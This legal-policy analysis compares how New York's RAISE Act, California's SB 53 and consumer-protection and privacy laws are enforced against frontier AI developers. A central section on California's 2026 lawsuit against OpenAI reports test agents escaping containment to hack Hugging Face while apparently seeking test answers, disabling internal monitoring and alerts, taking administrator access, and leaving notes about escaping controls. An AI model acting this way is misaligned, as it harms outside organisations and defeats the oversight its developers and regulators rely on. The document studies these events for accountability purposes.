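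To build, release or run a frontier model in New York, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the office and pay its share of the costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and three contact people who must answer questions from the state, but it contains nothing about safety. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if its contents materially change, and the office publishes a list of who has filed.

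The office receives safety information separately, through the incident reports and summaries on internal use that New York, much like California, requires from developers. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office is only required to review the developers' reports.

New York's office can also write rules, which may prove to be its most important power. The act lets it consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as disclosing what happened after an incident, if these would promote safety and transparency. California's Department of Technology, by contrast, can only recommend that the legislature make changes. If New York's office required developers to file a report after each incident, a company that refused would arguably have failed to send a document "required" under the act, and the attorney general could seek up to $1 million for violating a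 duty the office had created. A developer would probably reply that the penalty covers only documents the legislature listed.

The office can punish developers itself, but only over registration. After notice and a hearing, it can charge a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file its disclosure statement or correct false information in it. It can also collect unpaid fees. A full year without registering would cost $365,000, which is about four minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. The clause is also badly drafted, because it applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term that the act never defines. The act gives the office no power to fine a developer for lying about a safety test, hiding an incident or ignoring its own framework.

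### What a supervisor adds if it cannot sue

The office could still make lawsuits more likely by finding violations. In the earlier example, skipping a test saved a developer $150,000 and carried an expected penalty of $100,000. Suppose that the office's questions and reporting rules raise the chance of discovery from 50 to 80 percent, while the attorney general still sues over one in five known violations. The expected penalty rises to 0.8 × 0.2 × $1 million = $160,000, and skipping the test no longer pays. But if the attorney general sues over only one in ten known violations, the expected penalty falls to $80,000, and skipping the test pays despite the higher chance of discovery.

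The handover between the two offices is therefore a weak point. DIGIT "shall consider" sending incident reports and risk summaries to the attorney general, which is more than California requires of its Office of Emergency Services, but it may decide not to send them. Under the June bill, the attorney general would have received the incident reports directly. The final act also drops the attorney general's right to see a nearly complete safety protocol, and it does not expressly let DIGIT demand the unredacted version. Private plaintiffs will see even less because, as in California, the reports are exempt from the public records law and the public will get only anonymized, aggregate information about incidents, which New York will start publishing in 2028.

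DIGIT may also pass reports to other governments. Narayan proposes that states share confidential safety reports over a platform that financial regulators already use. If New York did so, California's attorney general could learn of an incident from New York before California's 15-day reporting deadline passed.

The fees give the office funding that rises with its costs, so it depends less on the annual state budget than most public enforcers do. The fees pay for administering the act, but the act sets aside nothing for the attorney general's lawsuits. The office also risks becoming lenient toward the few companies it supervises, because they fund it. The research on nuclear regulation that Stephenson cites suggests how a concentrated industry can soften its regulator through lobbying. An attorney general, who is outside the office and does not have to deal with the same few companies every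 week, might be more willing to bring a case.

On November 17, 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit led by Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division. According to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), the unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and also work on chatbots and suicidal users, intimate images, privacy, cybersecurity and online scams. Many of those cases have identifiable victims, so the unit may give less attention to an unpublished risk assessment. The unit was still hiring when James announced it, six weeks before the act was due to take effect.

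The attorney general's best leads will probably come from employees. In September, James's office publicized a portal for technology workers who want to report dangerous or illegal AI development. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provision like the one in California's SB 53, but New York's general whistleblower statute, section 740 of the Labor Law, partly fills the gap. It lets workers sue an employer that retaliates against them for reporting what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. It also covers individual contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out.

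### The FAIR Business Practices Act and section 349

The same month Hochul signed the RAISE Act, New York also revised its main consumer-protection law, section 349, which had banned only deceptive practices. The Fostering Affordability and Integrity through Reasonable (FAIR) Business Practices Act extended the ban to unfair and abusive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. It is abusive if, for example, it takes unreasonable advantage of someone's inability to understand a product's risks.

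Only the attorney general can sue over the two new categories, while private plaintiffs keep the deception claims they already had. Selling access to an untested model might be unfair even if the developer never made a false promise about testing. In New York, only the attorney general could bring that case, but in California a private plaintiff who had lost money could try to bring it under the UCL's "unfair" ground. The attorney general can also seek up to $5,000 per violation of section 349. If a court counted each affected customer as a violation, the maximum penalties for 200 customers would match the maximum for a first violation of the RAISE Act.

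A private plaintiff under section 349 has to show that the practice was aimed at consumers, was materially misleading, and caused an injury. The plaintiff does not have to prove intent to deceive or the kind of reliance on the statement that ordinary fraud requires. A winning plaintiff receives actual damages or $50, whichever is greater. If the company acted willfully or knowingly, the court can triple the damages, up to $1,000. The court can also issue an injunction and make the company pay the plaintiff's legal fees. The state's ban on false advertising sets minimum damages of $500, though a developer would dispute that a technical safety framework is an advertisement.

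An individual is unlikely to sue a major AI company for $50, so private enforcement would depend largely on class actions. The choice of court matters because New York's civil procedure rules bar class actions seeking statutory minimum damages unless the statute specifically allows them, and section 349 doesn't. In *Shady Grove v. Allstate* (2010), the US Supreme Court held that this bar does not apply in federal court.

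If 200,000 New Yorkers each paid for a chatbot for a year, and a false safety claim raised its price by $1 a month, their actual losses would be $12 each, or $2.4 million in total. A class could seek that amount in state court. In federal court, the same class could seek $50 each, or $10 million. For a single false claim, that is ten times the maximum penalty for a first violation of the RAISE Act.

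Juries have reached verdicts of this kind. In *Montera v. Premier Nutrition*, New York buyers of Joint Juice, a drink advertised as good for the joints, won a class action in a federal court in California. The jury put their actual losses at about $1.5 million. The combined minimums under both New York statutes for each of 166,249 units would have totaled about $91 million, but the trial judge reduced that to $8.3 million, or $50 a unit. In 2024 the appeals court upheld liability but told the judge to reconsider the statutory damages. Defendants therefore have some protection from very large awards, but they cannot predict how much.

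Applying this to catastrophic risk is harder. In *Small v. Lorillard Tobacco* (1999), smokers argued that they would not have bought cigarettes if the manufacturers had been honest about nicotine. New York's highest court ruled that being deceived into a purchase is not in itself an injury. Customers of an AI company would need to show something more, such as an inflated price. Parents would plausibly pay extra for a chatbot that is safe for children, but it is much less clear that anyone pays extra because a company says its model will not help a stranger build a biological weapon, which is the kind of statement the RAISE Act covers. Users of the free version would find it even harder to prove a loss.

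Section 349 also requires the deception to take place in a transaction in New York, so residents of other states generally cannot join. Customers who agreed to individual arbitration may not be able to form a class. The section also provides no remedy when a developer secretly fails to report an incident, because customers saw no statement and probably do not know that anything happened.

### Outside audits in New York and Illinois

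Two identical New York bills from 2026 would make hidden violations easier to find. Senator Gounardes introduced the first on May 15, and it went to the Senate Committee on Internet and Technology (New York State Senate, 2026). The second reached the Assembly on July 29 and went to the Committee on Science and Technology (New York State Assembly, 2026). Both would have to start again in January 2027 if the legislature does not pass them before its two-year term ends.

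They would require every large frontier developer to hire an outside verifier each year. The verifier would see unredacted documents and report on whether the developer had followed its framework, whether its redactions were justified and whether its public statements matched the findings. Developers could choose their own verifiers at first, as long as neither side had a financial stake in the other. From 2029 they would have to use one that DIGIT had accredited. The attorney general and DIGIT could inspect the full report, and a developer that failed to comply would face the same $1 million and $3 million maximums.

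These bills would not give private plaintiffs a new right to sue, but the summary that the verifier would have to publish within 60 days might be nearly as useful to them. If it revealed that a developer had skipped tests it claimed to have run, customers could cite those facts in a section 349 complaint. They would then have a better chance of surviving a motion to dismiss and obtaining the company's own records.

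Illinois's SB 315, which became law on July 6, 2026, requires annual outside audits. It will be an early test of whether enough qualified auditors exist, which California's legislative staff had doubted.

California and New York, meanwhile, have settled on these enforcement terms:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can seek the main penalties | Only the attorney general | The attorney general |
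| Wording on private suits | No separate clause; the penalty action is for the attorney general "only" | The act creates no private right of action |
| Claims under other laws | Preserved | Preserved |
| Highest penalty for a large frontier developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Injunction against a breach of the disclosure rules | Not under the act | Not under the act |
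| Penalties that an agency can impose | None | $1,000 a day for missing or false registration, plus unpaid fees |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Department of Financial Services office, within 72 hours |
| Passing reports to the attorney general | Optional | The office must consider it |
| New reporting duties by regulation | No; the Department of Technology recommends changes to the legislature | Yes |
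| Outside audits | None | None; two bills would add them |
| Retaliation suits by employees | Under the act and general whistleblower law | Under general whistleblower law |

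## California's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over how it tests its models, four months after AI agents from one of its tests hacked another company. The lawsuit is the main test so far of whether an attorney general will take on a leading AI developer. It may reveal less about SB 53, because the complaint's title page cites two older state laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute.

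### From the hack to the lawsuit

In July, OpenAI was testing how well some experimental models could carry out cyberattacks. The models' agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment but reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Bonta alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face believes the agents were looking for the answers to the test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

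Other states responded publicly before California did. On August 3, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced a letter from the attorneys general of 15 states. All 15 were Republicans, according to *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (Mack, 2026). California, whose attorney general is a Democrat, did not sign the letter. The attorneys general demanded that OpenAI keep all relevant records, protect employees who reported unlawful or harmful conduct, and stop the tests that had led to the hack until it could show that they were safe (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

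The letter put OpenAI on formal notice to preserve evidence, including any notes that an agent had left "for future versions of itself" about escaping OpenAI's controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). A letter cannot force a company to stop anything, but a company that destroys records after such a notice risks sanctions if the case reaches court.

Alabama, one of the 15 states, went further on August 24, when its attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether it had violated state consumer-protection law, according to Gold's (2026) *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*.

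Bonta opened a formal investigation in early September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to a summary of Politico's reporting in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). On September 30 he served an investigative subpoena, which the California Attorney General's Office announced the next day in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued 47 days after that.

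California filed its complaint four months after the announcement, which is fast for a case this complicated. But the state did not have to discover the problem itself, because Hugging Face noticed the attack and OpenAI announced it. For the deterrence formula, the lawsuit suggests that the chance of a suit is high once a violation is widely known. It is little evidence of how likely anyone is to discover a skipped test or a false line in a safety report if no public incident follows.

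### The alleged false assurances

The defendants are OpenAI Group PBC, the company's for-profit arm, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that they misled customers and the public about how they contained dangerous models. OpenAI allegedly claimed that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to keep them from breaking out and causing damage. It also allegedly assured the public that it strictly controlled and constantly oversaw its experimental tests.

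Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, without the protections it builds into its public products. In the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. It learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies.

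Some of these claims will be easier to prove than others. If OpenAI promised "constant oversight" and nobody noticed hundreds of agents attacking another company for two days, the promise looks false. An assurance that it had "appropriate safeguards" is vaguer, and OpenAI could argue that its safeguards met the standards of the time. The UCL's fraudulent ground helps the state because Bonta does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone.

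In the complaint, Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's agents gained unauthorized access to, or attacked, databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases containing health information. A swarm of agents allegedly obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. According to Boone, the complaint cites an early October report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

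### Eighty incidents and twenty-seven disclosures

The allegation most directly relevant to disclosure is that OpenAI told the public about fewer incidents than it reported to the attorney general's office. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the state, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

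The gap of more than 50 looks bad, but it does not by itself prove deception. OpenAI may have used a broader definition of losing control when it answered investigators than when it wrote for the public. It also had no general duty to publish every incident. SB 53 requires confidential reports to the state, and only for critical safety incidents, so OpenAI would have broken that law only if some of the undisclosed cases met its narrow definition. The state would have a stronger UCL claim if OpenAI presented the 27 as a complete list or as evidence that the problem was small.

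Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organisations by September 30. The models had bypassed these organisations' security controls, or had harmed or might have disrupted their websites or services. The notices make it harder to argue that OpenAI hid the whole problem, but they do not close the gap, because one incident can affect many organisations and an escape that stays inside OpenAI's network affects none.

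Bonta also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. He says the company answered his subpoenas with some public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said that since the hack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for detecting agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He also said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. Boone does not quote any reply from him about the figures of 80 and 27.

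The claim that others have the same problem has some support. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) cites testimony to Congress from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. A shared weakness is not much of a defence to the charge of having promised something better, but it is a more serious objection to the attorney general's choice of target. *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Bonta told a conference on September 30 that his office was also looking "very closely" at Anthropic.

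### Why the state may have preferred older laws

The nuisance statute on the title page is section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets authorised public officials act against a public nuisance. If Bonta were seeking SB 53's own penalty, he would normally cite that act there too, and Xinhua's account of what he wants from the court does not include that penalty. SB 53 could still play a part in the case. Bonta could borrow it under the UCL's "unlawful" ground, and lawyers list borrowed statutes in the body of a complaint, not necessarily on its first page. He could also ask the court for permission to add an SB 53 claim later.

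Bonta has not publicly explained the choice, but there are several plausible reasons for it.

One possible reason for the state to avoid SB 53 is the act's definition of a critical safety incident. The hack did not kill or injure anyone, so OpenAI had to report it only if it fell into the act's category for models that deceive their developers, which excludes tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI could argue that the hack took place during a test, and the state could respond that OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. The agents that disabled monitoring inside the company may fit the definition better. A failure-to-report claim would therefore be uncertain, but the definition doesn't explain why the state would avoid SB 53's other prohibitions.

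The ban on misleading statements seems to fit the facts better, but unless the statements were about compliance with the published framework, Bonta would have to connect OpenAI's assurances about its test environments to catastrophic risk. OpenAI would reply that the assurances were about ordinary security, and it could also invoke the good-faith exception. The UCL has no such exception and covers deceptive business statements about risks of any size.

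The UCL also has the advantage of covering older statements. Bonta alleges that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and repeatedly assured people about its safeguards while developing its products. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so it cannot be used to punish statements from 2025, whereas the UCL allows suits over conduct in the previous four years.

The most convincing reason is that the state wants a court to change how OpenAI runs its tests. SB 53 offers only a penalty for breaking its disclosure rules. Bonta is asking for civil penalties, but also for restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and orders that OpenAI stop the alleged unlawful practices and abate the alleged nuisance.

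Suing under older laws also carries less risk of losing. California courts have decided UCL cases for decades, while nobody has yet established what counts as a single violation of SB 53. Bonta can also name the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant under the UCL without proving that a nonprofit parent is a "large frontier developer".

If these are the reasons, the suit should encourage people who want attorneys general to act, but it is weaker evidence that SB 53 is useful, because a state without a frontier AI law could have brought much the same case.

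### What public nuisance adds

A public nuisance is an unreasonable and substantial interference with a right shared by a community or a large number of people. Traditional examples are a polluted river and a blocked road. A court can order whoever is responsible to abate the nuisance, meaning to end or remove it. In California, private individuals can sue over a public nuisance only if it injures them in a special way, so someone who merely fears the next escape could not bring this claim.

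Bonta's theory is that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), in which the California Attorney General's Office announced the lawsuit, argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's "unsafe experiments". Unlike the claim about misleading assurances, this theory does not depend on what OpenAI told anyone about its safety measures.

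California courts have accepted ambitious nuisance claims before. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes while knowing that it was dangerous, and required them to pay into a fund for cleaning up older houses. That paint was already on the walls, whereas OpenAI's future tests might harm nobody. The company can also argue that it has already removed the danger by isolating its test environments better, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. The state will probably respond by citing the incidents that came to light after July.

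Such improvements would weaken the case for an injunction, but the attorney general could still seek penalties for past violations of the UCL. This puts the attorney general in a better position than the environmental group in *Steel Co.*, whose case failed because the manufacturer had already complied.

### The price of a violation

The UCL's maximum penalty per violation is much smaller than SB 53's. Xinhua reports that the state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If both defendants are liable for the same violation, the maximum is $5,000, so 200 such violations would equal one maximum penalty of $1 million under SB 53. The total therefore depends on how the court counts violations.

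The figures below use the lawsuit's numbers where available. The ten misleading documents and the million customers are hypothetical, and the SB 53 column assumes the state could prove a violation of that act.

| What counts as one violation | Number | UCL maximum, two defendants | SB 53 maximum, one developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each misleading document | 10 | $50,000 | $10 million |
| Each undisclosed incident | 53 | $265,000 | $53 million if OpenAI had to report every one; nothing if it had to report none |
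| Each loss of control | 80 | $400,000 | $80 million if every one broke the published framework |
| Each agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million | $1 million if the attack was one breach |
| Each customer who received one misleading statement | 1 million | $5 billion | $1 million if the statement was one violation |

If the court counts incidents, the penalty would hardly matter to the developer in the earlier examples. With annual revenue of $50 billion, $400,000 is about four minutes of sales. SB 53 penalties for the same 80 incidents could total $80 million, but only if each incident broke a commitment in the developer's published framework. If the court counts customers instead, UCL penalties could be far larger than those under SB 53.

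California courts have sometimes counted violations in ways that produce very large penalties. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, under the UCL and a related false advertising law. The trial judge had counted each marketing communication, such as a printed brochure, as a separate violation and set the penalty at $1,250 per violation. That approach would suit promises in materials that OpenAI sent to its customers, but it is harder to apply to a technical post on a website because the state would need evidence of how many Californians saw it.

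Any penalty could be less than $5 billion, because judges can set UCL penalties below the maximum. They have to consider how serious the misconduct was, how long it lasted, whether it was willful and how much the defendant owns. The constitutional ban on excessive fines also limits the amount. Still, a company deciding whether to settle has to consider the amount in the bottom row of the table, and the uncertainty gives the state bargaining power that a fixed maximum of $1 million would not.

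### What the subpoena gave the state

Without a subpoena, a private plaintiff would have had to build a complaint from public information. OpenAI had announced the hack, published a report on August 26 and disclosed 27 incidents, and Hugging Face had given its own account of the attack. A customer's lawyer could have compared these accounts with OpenAI's earlier promises and written a credible complaint about misleading statements, but would not have known that OpenAI had counted more than 80 incidents. OpenAI admitted this to the attorney general's office, either in answer to a subpoena or in related discussions, and Bonta could then allege that the public account left out most of the problem.

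According to Bonta, OpenAI gave his office mostly public material and redacted messages during the investigation. SB 53 gives the attorney general no express right to unredacted documents. The office can ask a judge to enforce a subpoena and, now that it has sued, can also use discovery. But a company can slow both processes by disputing every document.

Employees are another source of evidence, but providing it can put them at risk. Bonta quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress would lead to a catastrophic loss of control. Duball cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. One of them confirmed that they had been the company's contact for METR and Redwood Research, which were helping to review the hack. OpenAI said that the three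 had mishandled sensitive information and violated its policies. SB 53's whistleblower protection does not cover reports to outside evaluators, so an employee who confides in them takes a larger risk than one who goes to the attorney general.

The suit also took staff time: the complaint names eight lawyers below Bonta. Cheng quotes him calling the matter "a top priority" and "all hands on deck", and an office can treat only a few cases that way. A smaller developer that published its framework late would presumably get less attention.

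### The 2025 restructuring agreement

OpenAI had already had to deal with Bonta's office when it wanted to reorganise its for-profit business, because the company began as a nonprofit and California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, October 28, 2025), Bonta described an investigation of a year and a half and "extensive negotiations". He said he had secured concessions ensuring that OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritise safety and stay in California.

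The resulting agreement was binding, according to Shopifreaks, and its security commitments included an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model.

This helped the state in several ways. The office had spent longer studying OpenAI's structure than most plaintiffs spend on a whole lawsuit, and it had dealt with the people who ran the company. OpenAI was also bound by an agreement. If the committee never reviewed the models that attacked Hugging Face, or reviewed them and did nothing, the state might have a claim for breach of that agreement without proving that anyone was deceived. That claim would give OpenAI a reason to settle even if the state never filed it. OpenAI also had more to lose from a long fight than an ordinary defendant, because it might need the attorney general's cooperation over its charitable assets again.

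Bonta had cleared OpenAI's restructuring and praised its safety terms, so when OpenAI's agents escaped nine months later, he had a personal reason to show that those terms mattered. That may have made him quicker to act against OpenAI than he would be against a rival.

Private plaintiffs had no comparable agreement, and the state has none in most other cases, because a developer that was never a charity would have had no reason to negotiate one. OpenAI is therefore an unusually favourable target, and an attorney general may act less readily against Google or Meta than the speed of this case suggests.

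### The case so far, and other states

The lawsuit is still at its first stage. In his weekly newsletter on November 22, Bonta accused OpenAI of putting "growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). A defendant in a California court ordinarily has 30 days after receiving the complaint to respond, and OpenAI will probably begin by arguing that the state's legal theories do not fit the facts. A ruling on that is unlikely before 2027, so the case is evidence that an attorney general is willing to bring such a suit, but not yet that the suit can succeed.

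California appears to be the only state that has sued over the hack. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* placed California's subpoena in a series of state demands, and Alabama's came five weeks earlier. Alabama Attorney General Marshall is investigating both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Duball mentions press reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to step up a federal investigation of OpenAI and other developers.

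At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI by November, but over ChatGPT's alleged effects on its users, including dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide. Florida's lawsuit, which predates the hack, relies on a similar pair of laws. The state sued on June 1 under its consumer-protection law and for public nuisance, among other claims, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). That is four times California's UCL maximum. The Florida Attorney General's Office also wants to hold Altman personally liable.

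Florida brought its case without a law like SB 53. Republican and Democratic attorneys general have both used general consumer-protection law against OpenAI, which suggests that a state's willingness to sue depends less on whether it has a frontier AI statute than on whether voters have heard about an incident or a group of victims.

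## How attorneys general have enforced consumer-privacy laws

California sued OpenAI after a hack that made headlines. Privacy laws are a better guide to how attorneys general treat violations that get less publicity because, like frontier AI disclosure laws, they are technical, cover what companies publish about themselves and rely mostly on public enforcers. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), in force since January 2020, lets people find out what data a business holds about them and tell it to stop selling that data. Individuals can sue under the act only over certain data breaches, so at first the attorney general enforced the rest of it alone.

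### Nine public cases in California

The attorney general has announced at least nine CCPA settlements.

| Date | Company | Penalty | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Sephora | $1.2 million | Sold data without saying so and ignored opt-out signals from browsers |
| February 2024 | DoorDash | $375,000 | Sold customers' data without notice |
| June 2024 | Tilting Point Media | $500,000 | Collected and shared children's data without parental consent |
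| July 2025 | Healthline | $1.55 million | Did not let readers opt out of targeted advertising |
| October 2025 | Sling TV | $530,000 | Made opting out confusing |
| November 2025 | Jam City | $1.4 million | Offered no proper opt-out in its games |
| February 2026 | Disney | $2.75 million | Did not fully honour opt-outs |
| May 2026 | General Motors | $12.75 million | Sold driving data while denying it |
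| October 2026 | Lyft | $1.8 million | Offered no opt-out in its app |

When DoorDash settled, Brasseur (2024) reported that Sephora's penalty had been the only public one in the CCPA's first four years. *On Data Privacy Day, Attorney General Bonta Focuses on Surveillance Pricing* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) and the releases published with it describe the next four. Disney's penalty was a record (Bloomberg Government, *Disney Hit With Record Fine in California Privacy Settlement*, 2026), but General Motors' exceeded it three months later. The latest settlement is Lyft's (California Attorney General's Office, *Privacy Rights Can't Be Left in the Rearview*, 2026). A $6 million settlement over a data breach at the genetic-testing company 23andMe may be a tenth case, depending on whether the office counts it under the CCPA (*Attorney General Bonta Secures $6 Million Settlement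 in 23andMe Litigation*, 2026).

The office announced three cases in the first five and a half years and six in the sixteen months from July 2025. Someone judging the act in early 2025 would have concluded that the attorney general hardly enforced it. SB 53 is less than a year old, so the lack of penalties so far is weak evidence about how it will be enforced.

The nine penalties total about $22.9 million, more than half of it from General Motors. *Consumers Must Be in the Driver's Seat* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) says the company sold the names, locations and driving behaviour of hundreds of thousands of Californians to two data brokers between 2020 and 2024. The ordinary maximum penalty at the time was $2,500 per violation, so even 200,000 violations would have come to $500 million. General Motors agreed to pay $12.75 million, or at most about $64 per driver. It reportedly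 made about $20 million from the sales nationwide, so the penalty was probably more than it earned from Californians' data but less than it earned in total.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Favoring Compliance Over Fines* (2026) finds that CCPA settlements stay well below the statutory maximum. SB 53 cases would involve far fewer violations, each with a higher maximum penalty, so settlements might come closer to the maximum. But a developer still has little reason to expect to pay the full $1 million for a first offence.

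### What investigators could see from outside

Anyone with a phone or a browser could see most of these violations. For example, none of Jam City's 21 apps had a compliant opt-out. The Sephora and Sling TV cases came from sweeps, in which the office checks many companies in one industry for the same fault. Even so, the work was slow. The office settled with Sling TV 21 months after announcing its sweep of streaming services in January 2024.

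General Motors is the closest parallel to a developer that publishes a false safety framework. GM stated in its privacy policy that it did not sell driving or location data, and its internal compliance program required it to tell customers how it would use their information. A customer reading the policy could not have known that it was false. California's privacy agency had started looking into connected cars in 2023, but the state's joint investigation began only after the New York Times reported in 2024 that carmakers were sharing such data with insurers. By then GM had been selling the data for about four years.

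Illuminate Education, a school software company, also made promises that outsiders could not check. It claimed that its security measures met or exceeded legal requirements. In December 2021 a hacker stole students' records using a former employee's login that the company had never cancelled. The breach affected three million students in California alone. The company settled with three states in November 2025, according to the California Attorney General's Office. The case was California's first under its law on pupils' data, which took effect in 2016.

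Violations of SB 53 divide in much the same way. The attorney general could enforce the duty to publish a framework with a sweep of five websites, but nobody outside a company can see that it skipped a test. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The privacy cases support that view. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymized yearly figures on the whistleblower reports that covered employees make under SB 53, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

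### How long the first case takes

In Virginia, Connecticut and Texas, only the attorney general can enforce the state's general privacy law. The table compares how long two of those states took to bring a first public case with California's record.

| Enforcer | Power to enforce, or law in force, from | First public case | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas attorney general | July 2024 | Lawsuit against Allstate, January 2025 | 6 |
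| California's privacy agency | July 2023 | Honda, March 2025 | 20 |
| Connecticut attorney general | July 2023 | TicketNetwork, July 2025 | 24 |
| California attorney general | January 2020 | Sephora, August 2022 | 31 |

Texas looks fastest partly because its first case was a contested lawsuit, whereas the other states' first cases became public only after the companies had settled. The Texas attorney general accused Allstate of paying app developers to include software that secretly tracked people's driving. He had also set up a privacy team a month before the law took effect. Connecticut's first case was much smaller, with the ticket marketplace TicketNetwork paying $85,000 over a barely readable privacy notice and tools for exercising privacy rights that did not work.

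Virginia's consumer-privacy law took effect in January 2023. Before suing, the attorney general must give a company 30 days to fix a violation, and cannot sue if the company does so and promises in writing not to repeat it. The office could therefore get dozens of companies to fix violations without filing a case, so the number of public cases is a poor measure of enforcement.

If SB 53 follows the same range, the first suit seeking its penalty would come between July 2026 and August 2028. For New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, the range runs from July 2027 to August 2029. This is a rough guide because it is based on four enforcers and because privacy laws cover far more companies than SB 53's penalty does. Each of the thousands of businesses covered by privacy laws has little chance of being the next defendant, while a single lawyer could closely follow the five or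 so companies subject to SB 53's penalty.

The attorney general's office brought the General Motors and Lyft privacy cases under both the CCPA, a newer technical statute, and the older, more general Unfair Competition Law. That practice makes it more striking that the title page of the OpenAI complaint does not list SB 53.

### Warnings that no public count includes

Until 2023, the CCPA also gave companies 30 days to fix a violation. The attorney general reported in July 2021 that three-quarters of the businesses that received a notice had complied within that time. The office had not yet announced any penalties, but it had already changed the way many companies handled data.

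Sweeps have a similar effect. In January 2026 the office sent letters to retailers, grocers and hotels asking whether they used personal data to set individual prices. Earlier letters went to data brokers, app makers and employers. Most recipients are never named in a press release, but the letters presumably get their lawyers' attention.

Even counting these warnings, most complaints do not lead to a public case. California's privacy agency received 12,546 complaints between July 2023 and March 2026, according to *Enforcement Update* (Macko, 2026), a presentation by its head of enforcement. By then it had brought roughly five public CCPA cases, or one for every 2,500 complaints. Many complaints must have been mistaken, or several people may have complained about the same company. Hudson Cook's *California Privacy Protection Agency Heralds a New Era of Privacy Enforcement* reports that the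 agency also had hundreds of open investigations in September 2025, most of them unknown to the companies concerned. Still, given these figures, the earlier example in which the attorney general sued over one in five known violations seems to overstate how often enforcers sue.

A private warning also does less for AI safety than for privacy. Sling TV could fix a confusing opt-out page and treat its customers properly from then on. A developer that released a model without a promised biological-weapons test can still run the test, but by then the public has already faced the risk the test was supposed to reveal.

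### Why voters added a privacy agency

California Attorney General Xavier Becerra, the first official to enforce the CCPA, doubted that his office could do it alone, and his staff expected to bring only a handful of cases a year. In August 2018, before the act took effect, he wrote to its legislative sponsors that it gave his office new duties without enough resources, and he urged them to let consumers sue over violations. A 2019 bill, SB 561, would have allowed such suits, but it failed after business groups opposed it.

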